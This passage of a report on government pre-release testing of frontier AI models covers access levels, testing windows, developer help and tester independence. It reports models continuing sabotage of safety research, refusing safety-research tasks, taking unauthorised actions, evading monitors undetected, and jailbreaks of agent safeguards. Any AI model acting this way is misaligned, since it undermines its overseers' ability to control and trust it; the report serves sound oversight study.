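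In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published the same month, Anthropic wrote that it ran automated tests of chemical and biological ability on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test to estimate the most the model could do. It gave much less detail about external testing. Anthropic wrote that it had provided "the model" to outside groups, including government organisations, for tests in areas such as hacking and weapons, but did not specify there which version they received or whether they could turn safeguards off.

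OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 includes sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's safeguards, its alignment and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Some of this work doesn't require a helpful-only model. Testers who want to know whether a product will act against its users' wishes should study the version those users will get, because removing the training to refuse may change other behaviour too. In September, UK AISI got no early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 at all, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

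For each government test, developers could state which variant they supplied, which safeguards were active and how often the model refused. This would make these accounts much easier to compare and would give attackers little help.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common vocabulary for describing external testers' access. It distinguishes access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for testing. It defines three levels of model access and pairs each with a matching amount of information to form Access Levels 1 to 3.

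| Level | What testers can use | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (Access Level 1) | Questions and answers, checkpoints, helpful-only variants, the model's written reasoning, switches for filters | Finding dangerous abilities and the more obvious weaknesses; telling a refusal from a lack of ability |
| Grey-box (Access Level 2) | Fine-tuning on the testers' own data, the probabilities behind each word, the filters' responses, limited views of the model's internal activity | More precise estimates; bringing out hidden abilities; better-aimed tests of safeguards |
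| White-box (Access Level 3) | Full access to the model's internal activity, control over how further training works, direct access to the filters | Finding abilities, or deliberate underperformance, that questions and answers can miss |

A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, from a list of possibilities, each with its own probability. If a model gives a dangerous short answer once in 1,000 attempts, testers who ask 100 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100). Testers who can see the probabilities can estimate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. That estimate could matter a great deal for a product that answers millions of questions a day.

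White-box testers can also look inside the model for signs of an ability that doesn't appear in any answer. Charnock and colleagues note that the evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights are public, and that outside testers had not tried them on closed ones. The methods may be less useful on the largest commercial models, but testers can't find out without access.

Helpful-only models belong to the lowest level of access in this scheme. Charnock and colleagues consider that level the minimum under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation. UK AISI's 2024 list asked for two things from the lowest level and one, fine-tuning, from the second, grey-box level. In 2025 Anthropic gave the institutes a different kind of grey-box access by sharing its classifiers' scores. Charnock and colleagues think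 the whole second level is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, noting that OpenAI had previously let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data.

The labels aren't settled yet. Charnock and colleagues count a model's raw written reasoning as black-box access, while a later report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, counts it as grey-box, even though it draws on their scheme. A developer that promises "grey-box access" has therefore committed to less than it may seem, unless it also lists what testers will get.

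### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that deeper access will help somebody steal a model, tamper with it or learn the trade secrets behind it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to set out these risks in detail in the RUSI report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. The report draws on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and Google supported the project. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers, so its ratings apply to government institutes only by analogy.

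Hurel and colleagues rate a risk as high when a type of access is the main thing that makes an attack possible, medium when it helps substantially, and low when it contributes only a little. These are some of their ratings:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from trade secrets | Tampering | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | Not applicable | Low |
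| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | High |

Letting people question a model carries some risk of theft because a competitor can train a new model on the answers. Access to internals is more dangerous because whoever copies the weights has the model itself. Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change internals the riskiest type of access, since an intruder could use it to remove safety controls or plant hidden behaviour. They count fine-tuning as this type of access, which may help explain why it is absent from both companies' 2025 accounts. The danger is smaller if testers fine-tune a separate copy that never reaches customers, as the RUSI report recommends.

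The RUSI ratings have no separate category for helpful-only models. Testers who query one through an API can't copy its weights any more easily than the public version's, so the added danger is mainly misuse. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Someone who stole a tester's password could do the same. If Anthropic is right about what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards, developers have good reason to control such variants tightly.

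Little public evidence shows how often testers cause harm. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Their closest real case is from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This leak is a strong argument against sending weights to many people, but a much weaker one against letting a government institute question a helpful-only model on the developer's own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently found that risk manageable in 2025.

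Some security measures would make the tests less independent. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators record and review test sessions, partly to detect theft. That conflicts with the companies' promise to keep no logs of UK AISI's tests. Passwords that expire automatically and access limited to a named task would reduce the risk of theft without revealing what the testers ask.

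The companies were least willing to share their models' weights, and the UK government dropped its request for them. TIME reported that the companies feared that if one government got the weights, many others, including undemocratic ones, would expect the same.

In January 2025, Irving acknowledged that some experiments could then be done only inside the companies. The institute lacked access to the weights, as well as the computing infrastructure and specialists to study them. He said it would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could allow such work without handing over the weights, either by building an API that lets testers examine a model's internal activity or by letting testers work on the company's premises.

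## How much time did testers get, and what did it rule out?

Testers need time to use whatever access they get. A helpful-only model will answer their questions on the first day, but they still have to find the prompts and tools that suit it, check the scores, and report while the company can still act on the findings.

### Who sets the window

The developer decides when testing starts and when the model launches, so testers can ask for more time but can't postpone the launch. If training runs late and the launch date doesn't change, testers have fewer days to test.

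Testers need to report a weakness early enough for the company to respond before launch. Suppose testers get a model 28 days before launch, the company needs seven days to repair a weakness, and the testers need three more to check the repair. They then have 18 days to find the weakness, write it up and convince the company that it matters.

### What fits into one, two or four weeks

The UK AI Security Institute's three tiers of testing give a rough idea of how much work fits in a testing window. The institute moves from automated tests to standard ones if a model seems more capable than earlier models in a dangerous area. It runs elevated tests if the jump in ability is large or the standard tests produce a worrying result.

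If the "several weeks" allowed for elevated tests means at least three, a model that triggers every tier needs at least five weeks of testing when the first two tiers take one week each, and at least seven when they take two weeks each.

| Window | What fits if each tier waits for the one before | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Automated tests, with a checked report only at the fastest pace | Standard and elevated tests |
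| Two weeks | Automated tests with a checked report; standard tests too if both go as fast as possible | Elevated tests |
| Four weeks | Automated and standard tests, even at the slower pace | A full round of elevated tests |

A US executive order of June 2026 named 30 days as the upper limit for early government access, but even that would be too short for the whole sequence. With a fixed window, testers are also most likely to run out of time on the most dangerous models, since a harmless model needs only the first tier.

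Testers can save time by starting the expert work on the first day instead of waiting for the automated results. Three weeks of that work would then fit into a four-week window. But testers would have to guess which danger the experts should examine, and would sometimes assign scarce experts to a model that turned out not to need them.

The effect of a short window depends on how often quick tests miss something that slower ones would catch, which the institute called a key open question. It warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because they are not very accurate and may not bring out a model's full ability. The slower methods also have gaps, because experts usually try each scenario only once, and trials with human users take too long to design and analyse for the institute to run them for every danger.

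### How the institutes used a "limited period"

The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes what the two institutes did with their window in autumn 2024, though it gives the length only as "a limited period". US AISI and UK AISI worked in four steps:

1. They ran draft tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might have held the model back.
2. They changed the prompts and the test environments to fix those faults.
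3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results and wrote the report. At this stage they also found and corrected a few bugs in the test tasks themselves.

The first two steps largely determine how much of the model's ability the third can measure. With another week, testers could repeat the first two or try a different scaffold.

The institutes acknowledged that users would probably discover techniques they had missed, both for improving the model's performance and for getting past its safeguards. Missing either kind makes a model look safer than it is. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a human worker would cost, and they noted that more time or more attempts might raise the scores. The scores are therefore best read as minimums, and readers can't tell from the report how far the model's real ability exceeded them.

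The testers wrote that more time, more resources and more varied agent designs would support firmer conclusions, and they planned more extensive tests after release.

### What testers can prepare in advance

UK AISI responded to short testing windows by doing more work before the model arrives. Its staff design the experiments, draft the report, and write down the threat they have in mind, the scoring method, the models or people they will compare the new model with, and the rules for elicitation. Research directors and outside advisers can then criticise the plan without using up testing time.

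By 2026 UK AISI had a large stock of finished tests. It had built two simulated computer networks for models to attack and had tried seven models on them before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It had also expanded a set of tests, first reported in November 2025, of whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. The newer version has 297 scenarios, according to UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Later in 2026 the institute released software that runs each test only until the estimate is precise enough.

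Preparation can't replace time with the model. Testers need to find the prompts and settings that suit it, and they may also have to deal with a danger nobody anticipated. If the model does something odd in the second week, they have to read the transcripts, form a theory and design a new test.

A prepared test may also prove too easy. After Mythos Preview beat one of the institute's simulated networks, the institute wrote that simulations without defenders would soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models, and that it would build harder ones with active monitoring. Testers who discover halfway through the testing period that a simulation is too easy are unlikely to have a harder one ready before launch.

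### When did the Mythos test begin?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI published its hacking test results on Monday 13 April, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). The institute may therefore have had less than a week with the model. ITPro later wrote that the institute got access when the model launched in April, which would be consistent with that timing.

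The documents from April point to an earlier start. UK AISI wrote that it had run its sabotage tests on a "pre-release" snapshot of Mythos Preview. In one test, the model took over a task in which an AI had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI published those figures on 27 April, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, had already reported them and credited them to unnamed outside testers. UK AISI had therefore almost certainly finished that work before the announcement.

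The evidence on the hacking tests is slightly weaker. Anthropic reported that outside testers found an early snapshot was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but that it failed on a simulated industrial system. UK AISI reported the same success and the same kind of failure six days later. The two accounts probably describe the same tests, although they differ on how long the corporate attack would take a human expert. Anthropic put the time at more than 10 hours, and UK AISI put it at 20.

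Neither Anthropic's account of the external testing nor the institute's posts give the date access began. Anthropic made the first early version widely available to its staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. If outside testers didn't get it before the staff did, they had at most six weeks before the announcement, and possibly far less.

The six days therefore measure how quickly the institute published, which varies a good deal from one test to another:

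| Model | What is known about the time before launch | From launch to UK AISI's publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | "A limited period" | 28 days |
| o1, December 2024 | A limited period | 13 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Testing began before the announcement, probably by no more than six weeks | 6 days (hacking), 20 days (sabotage) |

In September 2026 a UK government spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release "only last week", which again confirms early access but not how long it lasted. For each test, developers and institutes could publish the date of first access and the last date on which findings could have changed the launch, without revealing any secrets about the model.

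### What the Mythos tests ruled out

UK AISI's most important findings about Mythos Preview were things the model could do, so a longer test would not have overturned them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks. It completed the 32-step corporate attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The institute concluded that, once the model had a way in, it could attack at least small, weakly defended networks without human help.

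The model's failure on Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial system, ruled out much less. UK AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Its performance on the simulations was also still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

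A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to institute results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that no model had passed Cooling Tower before. The newer checkpoint may have been better, so this does not prove that the first test was too short. But by mid-May, the April failure no longer showed what the newer version could do.

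The number of attempts also limits what testers can rule out. A model that fails a task ten times in a row may still have a real chance of success. One that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten times running in about one test out of 20 (0.74^10). To rule out a success rate of 5% or more with the same confidence, testers would need 59 failures in a row. Testers can also miss rare misbehaviour if they do too few runs. In a later set of UK AISI hacking tests, which included Claude Mythos 5, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eWeek. At that rate, testers with time for only ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of seeing none.

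Testers can run many attempts in parallel if the developer gives them enough capacity, but the steps within each attempt must run in order, and for some tasks those steps are slow. Anthropic had unnamed outside testers examine whether Mythos Preview could do AI research. They gave it a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution and counted how many of the five key insights it rediscovered. Mythos Preview found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to reach the insights Mythos Preview found.

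Anthropic wrote that the model was "severely time constrained" in this work, because each experiment takes a long time to run and the testers could fit in only a few. Anthropic blamed the missing fifth insight partly on the lack of time and partly on the model's weaknesses, such as poor judgement about which of its ideas were good. With more time, testers might have learned how much each cause contributed.

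Anthropic concluded that the model could not dramatically speed up AI research, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. The main reason it gave was its staff's experience of using the model every day. Outside testers had no comparable period of everyday use to help them check that judgement.

### The case against waiting longer

Companies have good reasons to resist a long testing window, the first being that delaying a release loses them money. UK AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anybody can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a company's lead over open-weight models is similar in its other products, a four-week delay uses up 13% to 23% of that lead. Its lead over other large companies is probably shorter.

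Delay can also harm people outside the company. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it. Another month of testing would have stopped those organisations from using the model to defend themselves for another month. But Anthropic could have reported the flaws it already knew about without releasing the model, so this argument applies only to the flaws that its partners would later find.

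Companies sometimes slow down when they consider a problem serious enough. While developing Astra, for example, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

A stronger argument against extending the single pre-launch test is that testers can learn more by working with a company continuously. In 2025, for example, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards on a weekly schedule, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account. Testers who work weekly for months can try an attack, see the company's fix and attack again.

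In earlier rounds of sabotage testing, UK AISI had found that Anthropic's models often refused to help with safety research. It looked for the same behaviour in Mythos Preview and found almost none. It also tested two checkpoints of the model. The earlier one continued somebody else's sabotage 12% of the time, and the later one 7%. Claude Opus 4.7, which the institute also tested before release, never did so. These results don't show that the tests caused any of the improvements, but UK AISI could not have seen the trend by testing one model once.

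Continuous work is a weaker substitute for testing before launch when a problem is hard to fix afterwards. CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that allowed an attack to succeed about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A company can't remove a dangerous ability from a model that quickly. It can restrict access or add filters, but some users may have exploited the ability by then.

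The release of Mythos Preview suggests a compromise in which a developer gives selected organisations access while testing continues. UK AISI's May results on the newer checkpoint arrived while Anthropic was still withholding the model from the public, so Anthropic could take them into account before a wider release without making its partners wait. Testers have this extra time only while the company restricts access.

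## Does help from the developer's engineers strengthen or weaken a test?

Testers who work with a company for months get to know the engineers who built the model and its safeguards. These engineers' knowledge can save testers weeks of guesswork. But the engineers work for the company that wants to release the model, and what they choose to explain affects where the testers look.

### What each kind of help does

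| Help | What testers gain | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical briefings | Prompts, tools and settings that suit the model | Engineers may pass on their own blind spots |
| Internal test results | A check on whether their own scores are too low | They may stop once they match the company's figure |
| Design documents and lists of known weaknesses | A plan of the safeguards and where a flaw would matter most | They may neglect whatever the documents leave out |
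| Live classifier scores | A measure of how close a blocked request came to getting through | They may concentrate on the filter they can measure |
| The written reasoning of a monitoring model | The apparent grounds for blocking or allowing an answer | The written reasoning may not be what produced the decision |
| Custom configurations | A separate test of one part of the system | The result may not hold for the finished product |
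| Suspended account bans | Uninterrupted work | They may find flaws that an outsider would be banned before reaching |

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, shows why the scores and the reasoning are useful. It can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Besides trained refusals, it had two automatic layers of protection against biological misuse. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower monitoring model then checked whether OpenAI's policy forbade the answer. All blocked answers look much the same from outside. Testers can see from the classifier's score whether it blocked a request easily or only just, and from the monitor's reasoning whether it blocked an answer for the right reason.

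Testers can quickly lose their accounts unless the developer suspends bans. According to the system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI sent two days of safeguard testers' conversations to the staff who enforce its rules, and they reviewed and banned the account of every tester who had been active.

Charnock and colleagues expect internal results and safeguard details to help outsiders find dangers the company missed and notice where it has set its danger thresholds badly. Testers can avoid stopping at the company's figure by recording their own estimate before they see it. UK AISI asked for internal results in 2024, but neither company's 2025 account of its work with the institutes mentions sharing scores from its own ability tests.

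### Four months of attack and repair

The fullest public account of such help is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). From May to August 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the company strengthened them between rounds. The testers met with OpenAI's technical staff roughly weekly to discuss specific problems. OpenAI also built new test configurations in response to the testers' results, which let the testers examine particular parts of the system more closely.

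The first rounds used o3, an older model, with an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. In the July system card, OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven and would give UK AISI the updated system for further testing.

By the end of August, UK AISI had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. It also used a set of UK AISI's jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring. Some of the flaws came from how OpenAI had configured the whole product, and they let harmful material pass in or out without triggering any safeguard. Testers who examined only the model, or only a filter, would probably have missed them.

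The ChatGPT Agent card allows a rough comparison between UK AISI and other testers. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety used an early version of the ordinary web interface and made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses, which let it past some layers of protection but not all. UK AISI, which could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, found the seven universal attacks.

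These groups had different skills and amounts of time, and may not have tested the same versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the help contributed. But it is consistent with OpenAI's judgement that the extra information made weaknesses easier to find.

### The flaws CAISI first thought useless

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent seems to have needed less help. CAISI used early access from OpenAI to learn how the system fitted together, and later attacked the public version. It found two flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

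CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, which worked about half the time until OpenAI quickly fixed the problem.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarises OpenAI's account but attributes the early mistake to OpenAI's engineers, whereas OpenAI attributes it to CAISI. If the engineers had assured CAISI that the flaws were harmless, their help would have nearly spoiled the test. According to OpenAI, the testers misjudged the flaws and then corrected themselves.

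### Daily contact with Anthropic

Anthropic describes even closer contact with the two institutes, with daily communication during critical phases and frequent detailed technical discussions. It doesn't say how many weaknesses they found, but it reports that it patched several and improved its detection systems. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic credits sustained work for discoveries of this kind, because outside teams need time to learn a system well enough to find its more complex weaknesses.

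Close contact on one project doesn't guarantee good conditions on another. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later in the same month it published this account.

### Who chooses what to test?

Anthropic wrote that its documents helped testers aim at "high-value testing areas" instead of searching blindly. This saves a lot of time if the company is right about which areas matter. But if it has overlooked a danger, its documents probably won't mention it, and testers who follow the documents will spend their time elsewhere.

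OpenAI gave both institutes specific biological queries, which they used to attack ChatGPT Agent's safeguards. It also supplied the malicious queries that UK AISI used against GPT-5.5 in 2026.

The two sides have to agree on what counts as a forbidden answer before they can call something a failure. A shared list of queries helps them do that and lets them compare one round of testing with the next. But OpenAI's account defines biological misuse by OpenAI's own policies, so a test based on that definition can show whether the safeguards enforce the policies, though not whether the policies forbid the right things. OpenAI acknowledged in the ChatGPT Agent card that its policy boundaries may sometimes conflict with experts' assessments.

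The company's choice of queries matters much less when the safeguards fail than when they hold. An attack that works on every query shows a serious weakness, whoever wrote the list. But if the safeguards block every query, the company may have trained them on very similar ones, which testers can check by adding queries the company has never seen.

### Keeping the questions secret

Testers can use secret queries only if the developer doesn't see them during the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this as one half of a "mutual privacy" problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to hide. For example, testers may need to know how the safeguards work, while the developer may want to see the questions behind a worrying result.

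Suppose a model can solve half of a set of 200 dangerous tasks, and the developer sees 60 of them. If the developer trains the model to refuse those 60, its score will fall from 50% to 35%, even if it can still do the other 140 as well as before. The developer may also train on test questions by accident, if it keeps records of conversations and later uses them for training.

Bucknall and colleagues give an example of testers guarding against this. The team behind ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on "semi-private" questions and kept its fully secret set off the company's computers.

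TIME reported an early answer to this problem, a compromise in which companies kept no logs of UK tests and testers entered nothing classified. The companies' promise not to keep logs was meant to keep the questions secret. If a company broke it, the ban on classified material would still prevent its staff from seeing state secrets.

This exchange limited what the testers could measure. They can measure laboratory skills by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, but they can't use a substitute question to find out whether the model knows a particular secret, such as a detail of a nuclear weapon.

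The no-logging promise also suits tests of ability better than tests of safeguards. A company doesn't need to see the questions in an ability test, but in the 2025 work on safeguards, UK AISI had to explain its successful attacks so that OpenAI could fix the weaknesses. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it still needed to work out with companies how much to share, so that they could fix problems without learning its full methods.

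One way to make secrecy depend less on promises is to use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can process data without revealing it to the machine's owner. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology data set in place of real secrets. It took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing the test and agreeing on what to run.

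Google DeepMind completed a test with real secrets in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators, including Singapore's AI safety institute, tested a small Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's answers either. NIST had announced its own work with OpenMined in March.

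This method suits a fixed list of questions, but it would have been much less useful for UK AISI's work with OpenAI, in which engineers had to study the attacks. In the 2024 trial, both sides reviewed and approved the test code before it ran, so a developer could have learned something about the testers' methods even without seeing their questions.

### When testers help to improve the product

The institutes improve the products they examine by finding flaws and checking repairs. UK AISI regards this as part of its job, and in 2024 it listed acting as a "constructive partner" to developers among the benefits of outside testing, alongside independent checks on companies' claims. It has since announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it also tests, as a way of "deepening our partnership". NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*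 (2025) describes CAISI as having "assisted American AI developers" for the previous year.

TIME observed that, from one angle, UK AISI could look like a "taxpayer-funded helper" to companies worth billions. The public still benefits if widely used products become safer. The harder problem comes at the next test, when the testers have to judge safeguards they helped to shape. They know those safeguards well but may have come to share the designers' assumptions, as accountants might if they audited books they had helped to prepare.

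Fixes also make the results harder to interpret. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that after outside testers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. The seven universal attacks UK AISI found might have been nearly all that existed, or a small fraction of hundreds.

Two teams working independently could compare their lists of flaws to estimate how many remain unfound. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 8, with 6 on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 8 / 6 = 16. Together the teams have found 14, so about two remain.

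The estimate of the total number of flaws is too low if both teams tend to find the same ones. That could easily happen if the company briefed them both on the same "high-value" areas, and the overlap would make it look as if they had found nearly everything. The estimate would be more reliable if at least one team worked without the company's guidance, but it could still be too low because some flaws are easier for everyone to find.

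UK AISI has also published how much expert effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request, though the institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested. Effort is more informative than a count of repaired flaws because it shows how hard a working attack was to find, but it also depends on the help testers receive. Experts who can read a monitor's reasoning may need six hours to find an attack that would take equally skilled outsiders weeks. Effort figures are therefore much easier to interpret when the institute also states what help its testers had.

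### Would a test without help be more independent?

Testers who refused all help would avoid most of these problems, but they would probably miss some of the failures that OpenAI considered much harder to reach without such access, and those failures would stay in the product. Attackers also outnumber testers and can keep trying for years after the release. Some may eventually learn how the safeguards work from a leak or a former employee, so it is useful to know what someone with that knowledge could do.

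This is a strong argument for accepting help, although OpenAI has an interest in making it. If the flaws were hard to find without help, the company looks generous for providing it and the flaws seem less serious. But CAISI's attack worked on the public version of ChatGPT Agent, which is a reason not to play down the flaws.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses the phrase "access-independence tension" for the general problem that the evaluator with the best evidence may not be the most independent one. Testers can reduce that tension by deciding for themselves which filter to attack, what counts as a failure and when to stop, since an engineer who makes those decisions influences the result. The engineer can still explain how a filter works, because testers can check the explanation by attacking the filter.

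Testers can accept a great deal of help if they still choose some of the questions, keep their own records and write their own conclusions. UK AISI's habit of drafting its scoring rules and the form of its headline statements in advance should make its testers less likely to be talked out of their standards. Testers could also start with a short round of attacks before any briefing, then continue with full help. The first round would give some idea of what a skilled outsider could find, and the second would show what more the help revealed.

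Testers are in a stronger position if they settle the terms with the developer before they start. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing in advance on access rights, the handling of sensitive information, conflicts of interest and legal protection. Clear access rights would make it harder for a developer to cut off access halfway through a test or stop testers from following up a worrying result.

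Such terms will matter more as evaluators move inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), tensions over publishing the evaluators' findings already threaten the independence of that work.

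The public record doesn't show how well the 2025 collaborations protected the testers' independence, because the companies published both detailed accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is only a few paragraphs long. It confirms that the work required in-depth access but, like NIST's statement, refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The institutes probably wouldn't recommend accounts they thought were false, but the companies chose which weaknesses and repairs to mention. Even UK AISI's favourable view of OpenAI's improved safeguards is reported in OpenAI's words.

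These accounts would be easier to judge if, for each collaboration, the institutes published the number of weaknesses they reported, the number they had confirmed as fixed and the share of test questions that came from the company. They could do this without describing any attacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, linking to a government annual report, write that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release tests, but that total doesn't show how many the companies fixed.

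## Did dependence make testers reluctant to criticise?

The UK institute relies on the companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to go easy on them. Its publications are better evidence of whether it did. They have some suspicious gaps, but since late 2025 they have also included several findings unflattering to the companies.

### The 2023 dispute over weights

TIME reported that relations with the companies became strained soon after officials asked for the model weights in 2023. The weights were the companies' most valuable intellectual property, and the companies had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft.

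Officials then realised that a chat interface was enough for the testing they wanted to do, and they dropped the request. They privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. TIME reports that they also concluded that the companies held the power, and that it was far more important to keep them friendly than to antagonise them and risk the access on which the testing depended.

The officials had a technical reason to back down as well as a political one, since the chat interface was good enough for the tests they had in mind. Their lesson was about what to ask for, and testers who are deferential when negotiating access can still be blunt when they write up their results. But a harsh report could damage the relationship with a developer just as a demand for weights could, so anyone who took the lesson seriously would probably consider that risk when drafting a report too.

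Irving made a similar point on the record when he told TIME that such relationships were hard to avoid in a voluntary regime. Two months earlier, Ilott and Leung had called the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work, which suggests they didn't think it had enough of either. But they were defending a plan that would have strengthened their own organisation, so they had some interest in putting it that way.

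This testimony shows that testers had a motive to hold back criticism, but TIME does not report that anyone softened, delayed or dropped a finding to please a company. That is only weak evidence that it never happened, because anyone who had done so would have had little reason to tell a journalist.

### What the institute kept back

The institute tested 16 models in its first year. TIME counted at least three that the institute had examined before launch: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The institute published reports on Claude and o1, but the Gemini Ultra test became public only when three people told TIME about it. Two of them said the test had found no previously unknown significant risks.

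If they were right, the institute had not published a fairly reassuring result, which is a reason not to assume that an unpublished test went badly. Their description leaves some doubt, because a test could confirm a serious risk that Google already knew about.

A longer gap followed the o1 report of 18 December 2024. Judging by the titles and summaries in UK AISI's dated list of blog posts, the institute published no post devoted to testing a particular company's new model until 26 November 2025. During those 11 months it was attacking the safeguards of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies wrote the detailed accounts of that work. This gap fits the charge of reluctance better than anything else in the institute's publication record.

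UK AISI may have published so little for other reasons. It had written both of its 2024 reports jointly with its American counterpart, which the Trump administration remade in June 2025, and it changed its own name and priorities that year. It later began publishing again, and the same list includes seven posts between 26 November 2025 and 23 October 2026 about tests of named models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Its legal position hadn't changed and it still depended on voluntary access, so dependence alone can't explain the increase. Perhaps the companies became more tolerant of criticism, or the institute became more confident that they would tolerate it.

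The institute sometimes publishes a result without naming the company. In December 2026 it included a model code-named DERWENT in a study of how easily monitors can catch misbehaving AI agents. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that this was the newest model tested and that the institute did not disclose which company had developed it. In one simulated test, DERWENT broke out of its restrictions without triggering an alarm in 32% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

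The institute more likely used the code name DERWENT because the developer had not yet announced the model than to spare the company embarrassment over an unflattering result. It named Claude Mythos 5.2, which reached 45% on the same measure, although it would have had more reason to hide that model's name if it were trying to spare companies embarrassment.

### The missing biology results

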